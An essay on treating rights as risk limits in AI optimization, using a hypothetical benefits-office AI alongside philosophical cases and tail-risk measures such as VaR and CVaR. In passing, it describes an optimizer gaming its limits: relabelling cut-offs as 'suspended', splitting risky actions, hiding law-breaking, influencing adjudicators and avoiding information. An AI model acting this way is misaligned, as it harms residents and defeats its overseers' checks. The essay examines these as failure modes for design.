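# Rights as limits on risk in AI optimization: chance constraints, tail-risk limits and cumulative budgets

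## Why a right becomes a limit on risk

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose between options by a score that adds up benefits across many people. A right, by contrast, protects one person from treatment that would be wrong even if others gained more than that person lost. Nearly every act carries some chance of breaching somebody's right, so designers who want a system to raise the total and also respect rights usually limit that risk. They may cap the probability of a breach, cap how bad the worst outcomes can get, or set a budget of risk that each act draws on. A *violation* is an outcome that breaches a person's right, as the system's designers have defined it. An *optimizer* is any process, such as a solver, a training algorithm or an agent, that searches for the highest-scoring option the limits allow.

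Suppose an AI runs a benefits office for 1,000 residents. It makes 10,000 decisions a year, ten for each resident. In each one, it decides whether to continue a payment, change it, ask for documents or stop it. Its score rises with the total help that reaches people, so it gains from deciding quickly and from stopping payments to people who no longer qualify, because that frees money for others. Each resident has a right against wrongful cut-off, which means the office may not stop a payment the resident is entitled to.

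### Weights and side constraints

One way to build this right into the office's AI is to give it a weight. Suppose a wrongful cut-off subtracts 100 points and a faster decision adds one. The AI will then accept a wrongful cut-off whenever it makes more than 100 faster decisions possible. Raising the weight to 10,000 raises that threshold, but a system that serves enough people may eventually be able to exceed it.

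The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in the 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treated rights as side constraints instead. They set out what nobody may do to a person, even in pursuit of good ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example that A may not kill B even when killing B is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. A side constraint therefore also differs from the goal of minimizing violations. An office AI with that goal would wrongly stop one resident's payment if doing so prevented three other wrongful cut-offs, whereas an AI under a side constraint would not.

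Nozick's reason was that people live separate lives. A person may sensibly accept a painful treatment to improve their health, because the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. When the office takes money from one resident and others benefit, the resident who bears the cost gets nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the argument suggestive but incomplete. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, can reply that it is rational to minimize net costs, whoever bears them. Nozick also left it unclear why rights should outweigh every other consideration except, perhaps, the need to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A benefits office doesn't have to settle this debate, since the law usually obliges it to pay people who are entitled.

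### Three answers to uncertainty

In the killing case, A knows what the act will do, but the office's AI usually has to act without certainty about the outcome. For example, a resident who stops answering letters may have moved away or may be in hospital. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* recounts that Nozick saw this problem and asked how small a probability of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate the right.

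The philosopher Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sorted the natural replies into three. One of these, zero tolerance, forbids any act with a probability of violation above zero. Huemer uses the example of promises. Any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so a person with zero tolerance for promise-breaking could do nothing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same point about machines. A literal "do not kill" might forbid a robot to drive, since every car journey carries some chance of a fatal accident. In the office, zero tolerance would rule out stopping any payment. It might also rule out every other option on the list, because a payment can lapse by mistake even while the AI does nothing.

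Maximal tolerance, at the other extreme, forbids only acts that are certain to violate a right. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition almost never applies. The office's AI could stop a payment that it estimated was 99% likely to be due if the gain elsewhere was big enough.

The remaining option is a threshold, some probability *t* between zero and one. Large enough gains to others can justify the act only if the risk is below *t*. Criminal courts already accept a risk between these extremes. Huemer observes that courts could never convict anyone if they demanded absolute certainty of guilt, and that if they accept anything less, a large system will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

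The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person as a sample threshold, and notes the obvious objection that choosing 0.1% over 0.2% or 0.01% seems arbitrary. No theory of rights supplies the figure. This probably doesn't rule out using a threshold in design, since speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and people can at least argue over a stated number. Huemer raises a deeper objection that two acts can each fall under the threshold while the pair exceeds it, which bears directly on a system that makes thousands of decisions.

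Many philosophers accept that people have a right against others exposing them to a risk of harm, as well as a right against the harm itself, as Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. The risky act then violates a right whether or not harm follows. But somebody must still decide how much risk the right forbids, as McKerlie (1986) pointed out in *Rights and Risk*.

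Huemer found it simplest to give up the strict priority of rights. If a certain violation counts against an act with a finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of violation counts with weight *p* × *W*, as in the weighted total, and the theory needs no threshold. But a finite weight still produces a threshold if the possible gains have a ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many lives there are, while killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 1,000. A 10% chance of killing then has an expected disvalue of 100, so no benefit can justify a risk above 10%. In general, if gains cannot exceed *B* and a violation has disvalue *V*, the effective threshold is *B*/*V*. Without a ceiling on gains, a large enough gain can justify any risk, even a certain violation.

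### The vocabulary of constrained optimization

Engineers have a standard form for pursuing a goal under a limit. The *objective* is the quantity to maximize, which for the office is the total help delivered. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. The *cost* is whatever the designers want to hold down, such as the probability or the number of wrongful cut-offs, and the *constraint* is the requirement that the cost stay at or below a stated level. For a policy π and a level ε, the problem is:

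maximize benefit(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ ε

A policy that meets the constraint is *feasible*. The optimizer searches for the best feasible policy and rejects any infeasible one, however high its benefit. *Right-to-Act* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking AI decisions before execution, has the same structure. The system may act only if every required condition holds, and meeting some conditions does not make up for failing another. These conditions are yes-or-no. A threshold turns an uncertain matter into such a condition, because "the chance of a wrongful cut-off is at most 0.1%" either holds or does not.

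Developers of machine-learning systems often instead add the cost to the objective with a fixed coefficient and train on the sum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argued, partly on mathematical grounds, that this is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one small example, the task is to minimize cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below a level ε that lies between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin *x* equals ε. The fixed-coefficient version drops the limit and minimizes cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. For any *c* below 1, the minimum is at *x* = π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any *c* above 1, it is at *x* = 0, where sin *x* is 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of the objective. At *c* = 1 the two ends tie, so no coefficient gives the right answer. An office that tuned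 its AI this way could swing between a system that cuts people off freely and one that never stops a payment.

A stated limit also improves accountability, because outsiders can check it and anyone who relaxes it does so openly. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Under a penalty, a language model that must produce no unsafe responses may still produce a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though that trade is not in the specification. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit mere preferences better, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may violate it on new data.

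### Caps for AI systems

A cap on law-breaking could permit only actions with a probability below 0.0001 of breaking any law, or only actions for which the expected number of broken laws is below 0.001. These match two technical senses of "risk" that Hansson (2004) distinguishes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*: the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation. An action can meet one cap and exceed the other. A 1 in 20,000 chance of breaking 1,000 laws meets the probability cap, but the expected number of broken laws is 0.05, fifty times the expectation cap. A 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking a single law exceeds the probability cap but meets the expectation cap. Either cap lets the AI act, which a flat order never to break the law might not, since the surest way to obey such an order is to do nothing. Either cap must also apply to breaking the law, not to getting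 caught, or the AI could meet it by concealment.

Both caps also depend on a definition of law-breaking that a machine can apply, and nobody knows how to write one in code. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, address this by deferring to courts. They propose that AI systems treat negative human rights, which protect people from interference, as constraints on whatever other goals the systems have. They leave positive rights, which entitle people to things such as education, mainly to the state. (The office's rule falls under negative rights. In their example, a right to health care includes a right that nobody obstruct one's access to it, and benefits are similar.) A behaviour accords with human rights if a designated adjudication system would judge that it does. The AI learns to predict these judgments and discards plans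 that risk failing them.

Bajgar and Horenovsky set the threshold at "extremely low but non-zero", to avoid paralysis. As a rough guide to the risk society already accepts, they cite about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles in the United States. The system blocks plans above the threshold and penalizes plans below it in proportion to their risk. The penalty for a violation is *R*max/*p*, where *R*max is the highest score the system could get from its task and *p* is the probability of violation at which it should always hold back. If *p* is 0.1%, the penalty is 1,000 times the highest possible score, the same arithmetic as in the philosophers' example. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that some tasks have no natural maximum score, and that imposing an artificial one changes which gambles the system will take.

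They also want the penalty inside the objective, because they fear that a system pursuing only its task and repeatedly running into a separate blocking module has an incentive to find the nearest plan that follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. They disagree with Ramirez and colleagues less than it seems, since a constraint applied during training shapes the policy itself and need not be a separate module. Still, an optimizer pressed against a limit will search whatever options the limit leaves open, however designers impose it.

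*Gaming* a limit means complying with its wording while defeating its purpose. The office's AI might label payments "suspended pending review", so that its records show no cut-off while the resident receives no money. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider a worse case, in which an AI influences the adjudicators until they would approve whatever it does. They count this among the main open problems for their proposal.

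### What a cap of 0.1% allows

Suppose the office's AI may take a decision only if its chance of wrongly cutting a resident off is at most 0.1%. That sounds strict. But a capable optimizer will tend to use the whole allowance, for the same reason that the solution to the cosine problem sat exactly on its limit: wherever extra risk buys extra benefit, stopping short loses score. If every decision runs at the full 0.1%, a year in the office looks like this:

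| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations | 10,000 × 0.001 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one violation | 1 − 0.999^10,000 | about 99.995% |
| Chance that a given resident suffers one, over ten decisions | 1 − 0.999^10 | about 1% |

The two probabilities assume that errors are independent. The expected number of violations, ten, does not depend on that assumption, though errors with a common cause, such as a faulty database, could occur in clusters.

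A cap on single decisions also allows *splitting*, a form of gaming that divides a risky course of action into parts that each stay within the cap, even though the whole would exceed it. Suppose closing a resident's case outright carries a 0.4% chance of wrongful cut-off, four times the cap. The AI could reach the same end in five steps over a month, beginning with a request for documents and a note that no reply came. Each step would add about 0.08%, so each would pass. McKerlie credits the philosopher David Lewis with the case of "repeated non-offenses", in which someone performs a series of risky acts, each below the permitted level, that together put one person at high risk. In the companion case, "conspiracies", different people each contribute one such act. An office that ran several AI agents, each with its own cap, could produce such a conspiracy without any agent planning it.

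## Deciding whose risk is counted, and over which acts

A cap of 0.1% allows very different behaviour depending on what the designers apply it to. The office could apply it to each decision its AI takes, to everything that happens to one resident, or to all the system's conduct over a year. Philosophers have argued over this choice since 2006, using an example of two imaginary skiers.

### The two skiers

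Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), asked how anyone could follow an absolute ban on killing the innocent without knowing for certain who is innocent. Tarsney describes their case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. An agent with a rifle believes that one ought to kill a culpable attacker to save others, but may never kill someone who poses a threat innocently. The skiers may be murderers, or they may have no idea what they are about to cause.

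Suppose the ban lifts at 95% certainty of guilt, and the agent is 96% sure about each skier, independently. Then the agent ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, which is below the threshold, so the agent ought not to shoot both. This violates agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do A and B. The chance that at least one skier is innocent grows with the number of skiers, and with seventeen it is slightly more likely than not.

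Jackson and Smith then imagine a marksman good enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. This single act has an 8% chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold forbids it, though it would have allowed two separate shots. The same problem arises when an office AI batches its work. If two stoppages each have a 0.08% chance of being wrongful, the AI can send them separately under a 0.1% cap but not in one file, although neither resident is worse off when they are combined. Jackson and Smith thought the problem of uncertainty defeats absolute prohibitions.

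### Judging each choice alone

Tarsney wants to keep thresholds, and begins by explaining where one might come from. Someone has tickets to a big game this afternoon but half remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house, and can't reach her to ask. Seeing the game is worth 20, and painting for its own sake is worth 5. Keeping a promise outranks any such gain, which Tarsney writes as +∞, and breaking one is −∞. If the chance of having promised is exactly 50%, the two options compare like this:

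| Probability of an outcome worth at least | +5 | +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Going to the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach two of them. Decision theorists say that painting *stochastically dominates* the game, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing a dominated option. If the chance of having promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, against 49% for painting, so painting no longer dominates. A threshold of 50% therefore follows from the structure of the choice, and nobody has to pick it. The threshold also depends on the facts, and drops to 40% if the home team has one chance in three of losing and watching a defeat is worth −10.

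This partly answers the complaint that every threshold is arbitrary, but the resulting threshold is too high for any benefits office to use. Tarsney admits that a judge should hardly be content with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. Dominance supplies only a minimum standard, so a stricter limit such as 0.1% must be justified on other grounds.

For the pair of skiers, Tarsney proposes a principle called Minimalism, under which the threshold applies only to single choices, and whether a combination of choices is permissible depends only on whether each choice in it is. Tarsney reasons that a constraint forbids a lie now even when it would save the speaker from telling five equally bad lies later, so constraints seem to apply to the choice at hand. Under Minimalism, shooting both skiers is permissible because shooting each one is. This holds even with a single bullet, because the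 agent independently controls whether each skier dies and so makes two choices with one movement.

If the agent can only shoot both skiers or neither, however, there is just one choice, and the threshold forbids shooting both because it carries an 8% risk. The agent may therefore kill both skiers with one bullet only if using two bullets was also an option. Tarsney accepts this result but calls it extremely counterintuitive.

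The problem is worse for a machine, because engineers, and sometimes the system itself, decide how finely its options are divided. An AI whose combined action exceeds the cap could split it into smaller actions that each pass. Minimalism also doesn't limit the total risk to one person over time. A thousand choices about the same resident, each with a 0.1% risk of a wrongful cut-off, together create a 63% chance of at least one.

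Tarsney shows in small steps how permitting a small risk of killing can lead to permitting killing knowingly. If one agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others for certain, then a thousand agents may each do so once, with different people at risk, although the probability that somebody dies is about 99.996%. One agent may then do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, a master button that works them all, or a single button that does the same thing without the others. In the next step, the risks are correlated so that exactly ten people die, and in the last, the agent also learns their names. The agent now knowingly kills ten people to save 10,000, which an absolute ban was supposed to rule out.

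Tarsney draws the line where the separate buttons disappear. Another option is to draw it earlier and say that one agent may not do what a thousand agents may, because each has a limited lifetime allowance of risk. Tarsney finds this implausible, since two people facing the same choice would then have different duties merely because one had used up more of a "moral risk budget". This is a fair objection for people, but the designer of an AI system has less reason to share it, because they answer for everything the system does.

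### Adding up what the agent does

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the skiers' problem affects any rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and forbids it past a fixed cut-off. No such rule can always give a consistent verdict while also allowing some risky acts, forbidding some that are not certain to be wrong, and treating the same conduct alike however it is described. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and the office runs a 0.1% risk with the same resident every week. The rule permits each week's act but forbids a plan to continue for eleven weeks, because the combined risk exceeds 1%, so the same conduct is both permitted and forbidden. The problem also arises for limits on expected harm or variance, as long as small amounts can accumulate.

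A second proof concerns forced choices. A server failure might leave the office with two options, one of which would wrongly stop about 20 payments and the other about 200. Both exceed the cut-off, so the rule forbids both, although the second is plainly worse. An AI with a hard cap therefore needs some instruction for cases where no available option meets the cap.

Lee-Stronach also finds absolutist rules that pass all these tests. One compares options by expected wrongdoing first, and considers benefits only to break ties. It gives a series and its parts the same verdict, and it has no threshold below which risks are ignored, so repeated risks to one resident count in full. But under this rule even a slight reduction in the risk of wrongdoing outweighs any benefit, including a certain one, so an office that followed it might recheck the same file forever.

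The other successful rule keeps a single scale but puts a ceiling on how much benefits can count, as in the earlier case where saving lives was never worth more than 100. Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. Someone still has to decide whether the ceiling applies to each act or to the whole course of conduct. If a killing counts as −1,000, a ceiling of 100 per act can justify a 10% risk of killing each time, while a ceiling of 100 on the whole course of conduct can justify only 10% in total.

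Lee-Stronach notes that a defender of fixed cut-offs could also respond by denying that a series of acts is morally the same as its parts, or by letting the cut-off change with the context.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, denies that the series and its parts are the same. Tenenbaum criticizes the "multiplicative model", on which the rightness of an act depends on multiplying probabilities by values, and argues that the product makes sense for someone trying to bring about as much of something as possible. A person who refuses to lie out of respect for others is not maximizing anything, so it is unclear what a 30% risk of a lie, times the badness of lying, would measure. Tenenbaum holds that risk changes what kind of act someone performs. Killing a person, endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk are different acts under different rules, and probability alone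 doesn't determine which of these acts someone has performed. A hopeless shot who is also a poor driver may be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him, but only the firing counts as endangering him.

A series of acts can then be a different kind of act from the individual acts in it. Tenenbaum imagines an employee who brings a dog to work in a large building where one unknown colleague is allergic. The colleague would be harmed only if stuck in a lift with the dog, so bringing it is permissible. The employee then becomes the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but riding all day with the dog makes an allergic reaction likely eventually, so the operator may not bring the dog regularly. An occasional exception is still permissible. Tenenbaum counts it as a merit of the view that it allows permissible acts to add up to an impermissible one.

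For the office, this means that failing to phone one resident may be excusable even if a policy of never phoning is not. That seems right, and it draws attention to the policy, which is what a training algorithm selects. But a designer also needs to know which acts to assess together. Tenenbaum treats founding a criminal justice system as a different act from holding its trials, and firing six guns in turn as no different from firing one equally dangerous shot, but offers no test that a program could apply.

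Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a rule for AI in which the threshold can change. The AI rounds each option's expected number of duty violations to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, then picks the option with the lowest result, breaking ties by expected benefit. Suppose the step is 0.002 expected wrongful cut-offs. An option at 0.0008 rounds to zero, so the AI may take it if the benefits are good enough. An option at 0.0012 rounds up to 0.002, so the AI rejects it if any other option rounds to zero. When such an alternative exists, the rule works like a cap of 0.001.

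Rounding has two advantages over ignoring small probabilities. First, it takes account of how many people are at risk. A 0.05% chance of cutting off one resident rounds to zero, but the same chance of cutting off 1,000 at once does not, because the expected number cut off is 0.5. Second, when every option is bad, it lets a large benefit decide between nearly equal risks. Risks of 10% and 10.01% round to the same figure, whereas Barrington points out that a rule which only ignores small probabilities would require the 10% option, however large the benefit of the other.

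The simple rounding rule fails when risky acts are repeated. An agent could split an act that is certain to wrong someone into 2,000 acts that each have a 0.0005 probability of doing so, and every one would round to zero. A footnote in Barrington suggests making the rounding finer once the agent has already taken some risk, but gives no formula. Setting the rounding step at twice the remaining allowance is one option, and it turns the rule into a cumulative budget. After an act at 0.0008, only 0.0002 of the original 0.001 allowance is left, so the step shrinks to 0.0004 and a second act at 0.0008 no longer rounds to zero.

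That would stop an agent from exposing one resident to many small risks that add up to a large one. It would also stop almost everything else, because the footnote's total includes all the risk the agent has taken, whoever bears it. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year on a total allowance of 0.001 could take an average risk of only one in ten million per decision. A fresh copy of the same AI, however, might start with its full allowance. The designers could prevent that by counting all copies as one agent, but they would have to raise the total to let the agent do more.

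### Concentrating the risk on a few people

Suppose they raise the budget to one expected wrongful cut-off a year across 1,000 residents. The budget limits only the sum of the residents' risks, so it would be met by either a 0.1% risk for each resident or certain violation of one resident's right with no risk to the others.

An optimizer has a reason to prefer the lopsided version. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability that resident *i* suffers a wrongful cut-off, and *v*ᵢ for the staff hours the office would save by handling that resident's case so carelessly that a wrongful cut-off was certain. If the hours saved rise in proportion to the risk, the AI's problem is:

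maximize Σ *v*ᵢ*p*ᵢ subject to Σ *p*ᵢ ≤ 1, with each *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1

The solution spends the whole budget where *v*ᵢ is highest. Say that 50 residents need an interpreter, and that carelessness saves up to 60 hours on each of them and 20 hours on anyone else:

| How the AI spends the budget | Highest risk to any resident | Expected violations | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 residents | 0.1% | 1 | 22 |
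| Evenly over the 50 who need an interpreter | 2% | 1 | 60 |
| All on one resident who needs an interpreter | 100% | 1 | 60 |

The budget does not distinguish between these. An AI scored on hours will put more risk on people who need interpreters even if it has no hostility towards them. It could also save hours by putting more risk on other residents, for instance those who rarely appeal. If the savings shrink as the risk to one person grows, the AI will spread the risk across more people, but it will still put more of it on those where it saves the most hours.

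Most people would reject the bottom row even if it improved the total. Tenenbaum observes that we would not replace our system of punishment with one that punished Jane, who is almost certainly innocent, even if the change reduced the total number of wrongful convictions. Nozick objected to weighing rights because the person who loses is not the person who gains, and a budget on total violations reintroduces that problem within the constraint.

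### Giving each person a limit

The direct remedy is to cap every *p*ᵢ as well. If no resident may bear a risk above 0.1%, only the top row of the table meets the limit, and the office gives up 38 hours of savings.

Limits of this kind also provide a reply to Jackson and Smith. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) hold that a constraint against killing rests on what each individual can object to. Each skier is entitled to have the agent be sure enough of his guilt, but the two do not form a further person who could demand 95% certainty about the pair. The 92% chance that both are guilty is therefore correct but has no moral weight of its own. They argue likewise that a policy of punishing the guilty breaches no constraint if the evidence meets the standard in every case, even though the policy will foreseeably catch some innocent people.

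The wider idea is the separateness of persons, also Nozick's starting point. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, argues that respecting it means considering each person's point of view separately. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, adds that a person can waive a claim without asking anyone, which would be impossible if the claim rested partly on other people's interests. It seems to follow that when 999 residents have had a safe year, the office has no right to impose their unused risk on the thousandth.

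But the protection depends on which risks the limit adds together. If it tests each act separately for each person, the office may still impose a 0.1% risk on the same resident any number of times. Tenenbaum, citing Huemer, notes that the reply from Aboodi and colleagues does not seem to cover small risks that an agent repeatedly imposes on one person known to be innocent. Shooting once at Mary with a revolver that has four of its six chambers loaded carries a 67% chance of firing a bullet. Shooting at her once with each of six revolvers, each with one of six chambers loaded, carries a 66.5% chance of firing at least one bullet, and nobody thinks that dividing the risk this way makes it acceptable.

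So the limit has to cover a person's total risk, from every act and every agent in the system. A resident who faces ten decisions a year can then be exposed to a risk of about 0.01% in each. The answer for the skiers doesn't change, because the agent shoots each of them once and each bears a 4% risk of wrongful death. The number of bullets no longer matters, nor does the number of files in which the office sends its stoppages. The answer is also the same in the case that was awkward for Tarsney, where the agent can only shoot both skiers or neither.

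### What a limit per person leaves open

Tarsney's thousand buttons show the weakness of a personal limit. Each person bears a 1% risk at every step until the last, even when it is certain that exactly ten will die. If 1% is within the personal limit, the limit is breached only when the agent learns who will die. Tarsney thinks it extremely implausible that the permissibility of killing some people to save many could depend on carefully avoiding information about who they are.

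Tenenbaum gives a starker case, in which city officials warn a driver that starting the car will release a virus. At any moment exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to it, and the virus moves so fast that it will almost certainly find and kill such a person within the hour. The driver wants to go and buy running shoes. The risk to each person on earth is about one in 7 billion, which may well be less than the risk an ordinary car journey poses to a passenger. No plausible limit on the risk to each person forbids the trip, yet it is obviously wrong. Tenenbaum argues that this is because a particular person will have been wronged once the virus kills, and the driver could foresee that.

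Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, traces the problem to how outcomes are divided. In his example, someone picks a pill at random from a pile of 10 million to cure a friend's headache, and treats any risk below one in 5 million as negligible. If one pill is poisoned, the risk is negligible. If ten are poisoned, the risk is one in a million, which is too high, but if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, all ten risks are negligible again. If each harmless pill also counts as a separate outcome, every possible result of the choice is negligible. A per-person limit likewise divides "somebody gets wrongly cut off" into 1,000 outcomes, one for each person.

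Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. Dividing an outcome into more specific ones doesn't make it more abnormal. If the office knows that its database sometimes mixes up files, a wrongful cut-off needs no special explanation, whichever resident it affects, so the office may not ignore the risk to any of them. Smith concedes that an outcome can be both abnormal and quite probable, and that the rule might then allow someone to ignore it, which is troubling.

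A more ordinary repair is to keep both limits, so that no resident bears more than 0.1% and the expected total stays at or below one. The designers then have to decide how the total limit should change with the number of people the system affects. With only the personal limit, an office that grows from 1,000 residents to 100,000 goes from one expected violation a year to 100, although nobody's limit has changed. With a fixed total, each newcomer reduces everyone else's average share. The designers also have smaller decisions to make about personal allowances. A resident who registers in December could bear a full year's risk in one month unless the allowance is scaled to the time remaining. A person with two files could have two allowances. People who are not on the list, such as children who depend on a parent's payment, have no limit until someone sets one for them.

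Limits on each person's risk are harder to apply when the victims of a harm can't be identified. Suppose a confusing web page discourages some eligible people from applying. The office may be fairly sure that this happens to a dozen people a year, but it will never learn which ones, so it can't count the harm against any particular person's risk budget.

A limit on risk can also give an optimizer a reason to avoid information. Barrington describes Ronnie, who is aiming a revolver at Amber with a bullet in one of its 100 chambers. If the bullet is in line to fire, many other people will die unless Ronnie pulls the trigger and kills Amber. If it isn't, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. Assuming that a 1% risk of killing is acceptable, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. But if Ronnie looked into the gun first, pulling it would be wrong whatever Ronnie saw. Barrington argues that an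 absolutist can accept this without being irrational.

The office could easily face a version of it. Suppose its AI plans to switch off an old payment system. Exactly one of the 1,000 residents still depends on that system, and no one has recorded who. Each resident therefore has a 0.1% chance of being the one, so the switch-off meets every personal limit. If the AI found out who it was, that resident's risk would jump to 100% and the plan would break the limit. One response is to change which probability counts. Steuwer defends a view that discounts a person's complaint only by the objective risk, which presumably means the chance that the facts themselves leave open. The resident's objective risk was near 100% all along, but the AI would have to investigate to find that out. A total budget of one violation a year would at least count the switch-off, which would use up the whole budget.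 In a city ten times the size, with a budget of ten, the same plan would fit within the total, and it would meet every personal limit as long as nobody found out who the resident was.

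## Choosing how risk is measured

At a 0.1% risk per decision, the office can expect ten wrongful cut-offs a year on average, but they can be spread across years in very different ways. The *steady* version of the office's AI makes scattered mistakes that cut off ten residents every year. The *batch* version makes no mistakes in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth it cuts off 100 residents because of a faulty batch of files. The *database* version relies on a single database that works perfectly in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year it fails and all 1,000 residents lose their payments.

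If the mistakes fall evenly, every resident faces a 1% risk per year in all three versions, so neither a cap on each person's risk nor a cap on the expected total distinguishes between them. But suppose the office has an emergency fund that can support 50 people a year. The fund covers every mistake under the steady version, but a database failure leaves 950 people with nothing. To account for this, the designers need a measure that depends on how the harm is distributed as well as on its average.

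### From the average to the worst case

*X* is the number of residents who wrongly lose their payments in a year, and α is a small probability, set at 5% in the examples below.

An *expected-cost limit* caps the average:

E[*X*] ≤ *d*

Here E[*X*] is the average number of cut-offs, found by multiplying each possible number by its probability and adding the results. All three versions average ten, so they all meet a cap of *d* = 10. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives a short proof of how often harm can exceed a given level under such a cap. Let the harm be slightly above some level τ with probability *p*, and zero otherwise. The average is then about *p* × τ, which stays under the cap for any *p* below *d*/τ. So with an average of at most ten, the office could still cut off more than 50 people in almost one year out of five. It couldn't do so more often, because those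 years alone would push the average above ten. A cap of 2.5 on the average would keep the chance of such a year below 5%, but it would also rule out the steady version, which never comes near 50.

A *chance constraint* caps how often harm exceeds a level:

P(*X* > τ) ≤ α

The American operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the chance constraint in 1959. With τ = 50 and α = 5%, it requires the emergency fund to be sufficient in at least 95% of years. The steady version always meets this requirement. The batch version fails because it exceeds 50 in 10% of years. The database version passes because it exceeds 50 in only 1% of years, even though everybody loses their payments in those years.

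*Value at risk* (VaR) comes from finance. It takes the probability as given and reports the level of harm:

VaR(α) = the smallest *x* for which P(*X* > *x*) ≤ α

For the batch version, VaR at 5% is 100, since harm exceeds any lower level in 10% of years. For the database version it is zero, since harm exceeds zero in only 1% of years. (Banks usually quote the complement, and would call this VaR at the 95% level.)

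A chance constraint is the same requirement as a cap on VaR, the smallest level that harm exceeds with probability at most α. If P(*X* > τ) ≤ α, then τ is one such level, so VaR is at most τ. Conversely, if VaR is at most τ, harm exceeds τ no more often than it exceeds VaR, so it does so with probability at most α. According to *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002), one of the main criticisms of VaR is that it can be the same for two distributions even when one has far worse extremes.

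*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst α of cases. Formally, it averages VaR over all probabilities from zero to α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, for *u* from 0 to α

The worst 5% of years under the database version consist of the 1% in which 1,000 people lose their payments and another 4% in which nobody does, so CVaR is (1% × 1,000 + 4% × 0) / 5% = 200. Averaging over all years in which harm is at least VaR would wrongly give ten, because VaR is zero for the database version and every year would qualify. Tasche's definition contains a correction term for this kind of jump in the distribution.

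Every VaR in that average is at least VaR(α), so CVaR is too. A cap on CVaR therefore guarantees the chance constraint with the same τ and α. Meeting the chance constraint doesn't guarantee the cap, however. The database version meets the chance constraint for τ = 50, but its CVaR is 200.

CVaR can also be written as the answer to a small minimization problem:

CVaR(α) = min over *s* of { *s* + (1/α) E[max(*X* − *s*, 0)] }

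The formula is usually named after R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, who, according to Tasche, introduced the measure independently of the group that called it expected shortfall. It can be read as a choice of how many people, *s*, the office sets aside help for in advance. Each place set aside adds 1 to the total, and each person beyond *s* adds 1/α = 20. For the batch version, the average total is 20 × 10% × 100 = 200 if the office sets aside nothing, 50 + 100 = 150 if it sets aside 50 places, and 100, the minimum, if it sets aside 100. For the database version, each extra place adds 1 and reduces the average total by only 20 × 1% = 0.2, so the best choice is to set aside nothing, which gives an average total of 200. The best *s* is always a VaR, so one calculation yields both measures.

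At α = 100%, CVaR is the plain average, and as α shrinks it approaches the *worst case*, the largest harm that has any chance of happening. For the database version, CVaR is 10 at 100%, 200 at 5%, and 1,000 at 1% or below. A *worst-case limit* caps that largest harm:

max *X* ≤ τ

This is again zero tolerance for harm above τ. Designers who use it normally list the conditions they want to cover and ignore the rest, so a limit on the worst case covers only the worst case they listed. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), which concerns machines such as self-driving cars, argues that proving complex AI models safe in every possible scenario requires too much computation and too much caution. It also argues that no complex safety-critical field has successfully adopted such proofs.

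The three versions compare as follows:

| Measure | Steady | Batch | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of more than 50 cut-offs | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Worst case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

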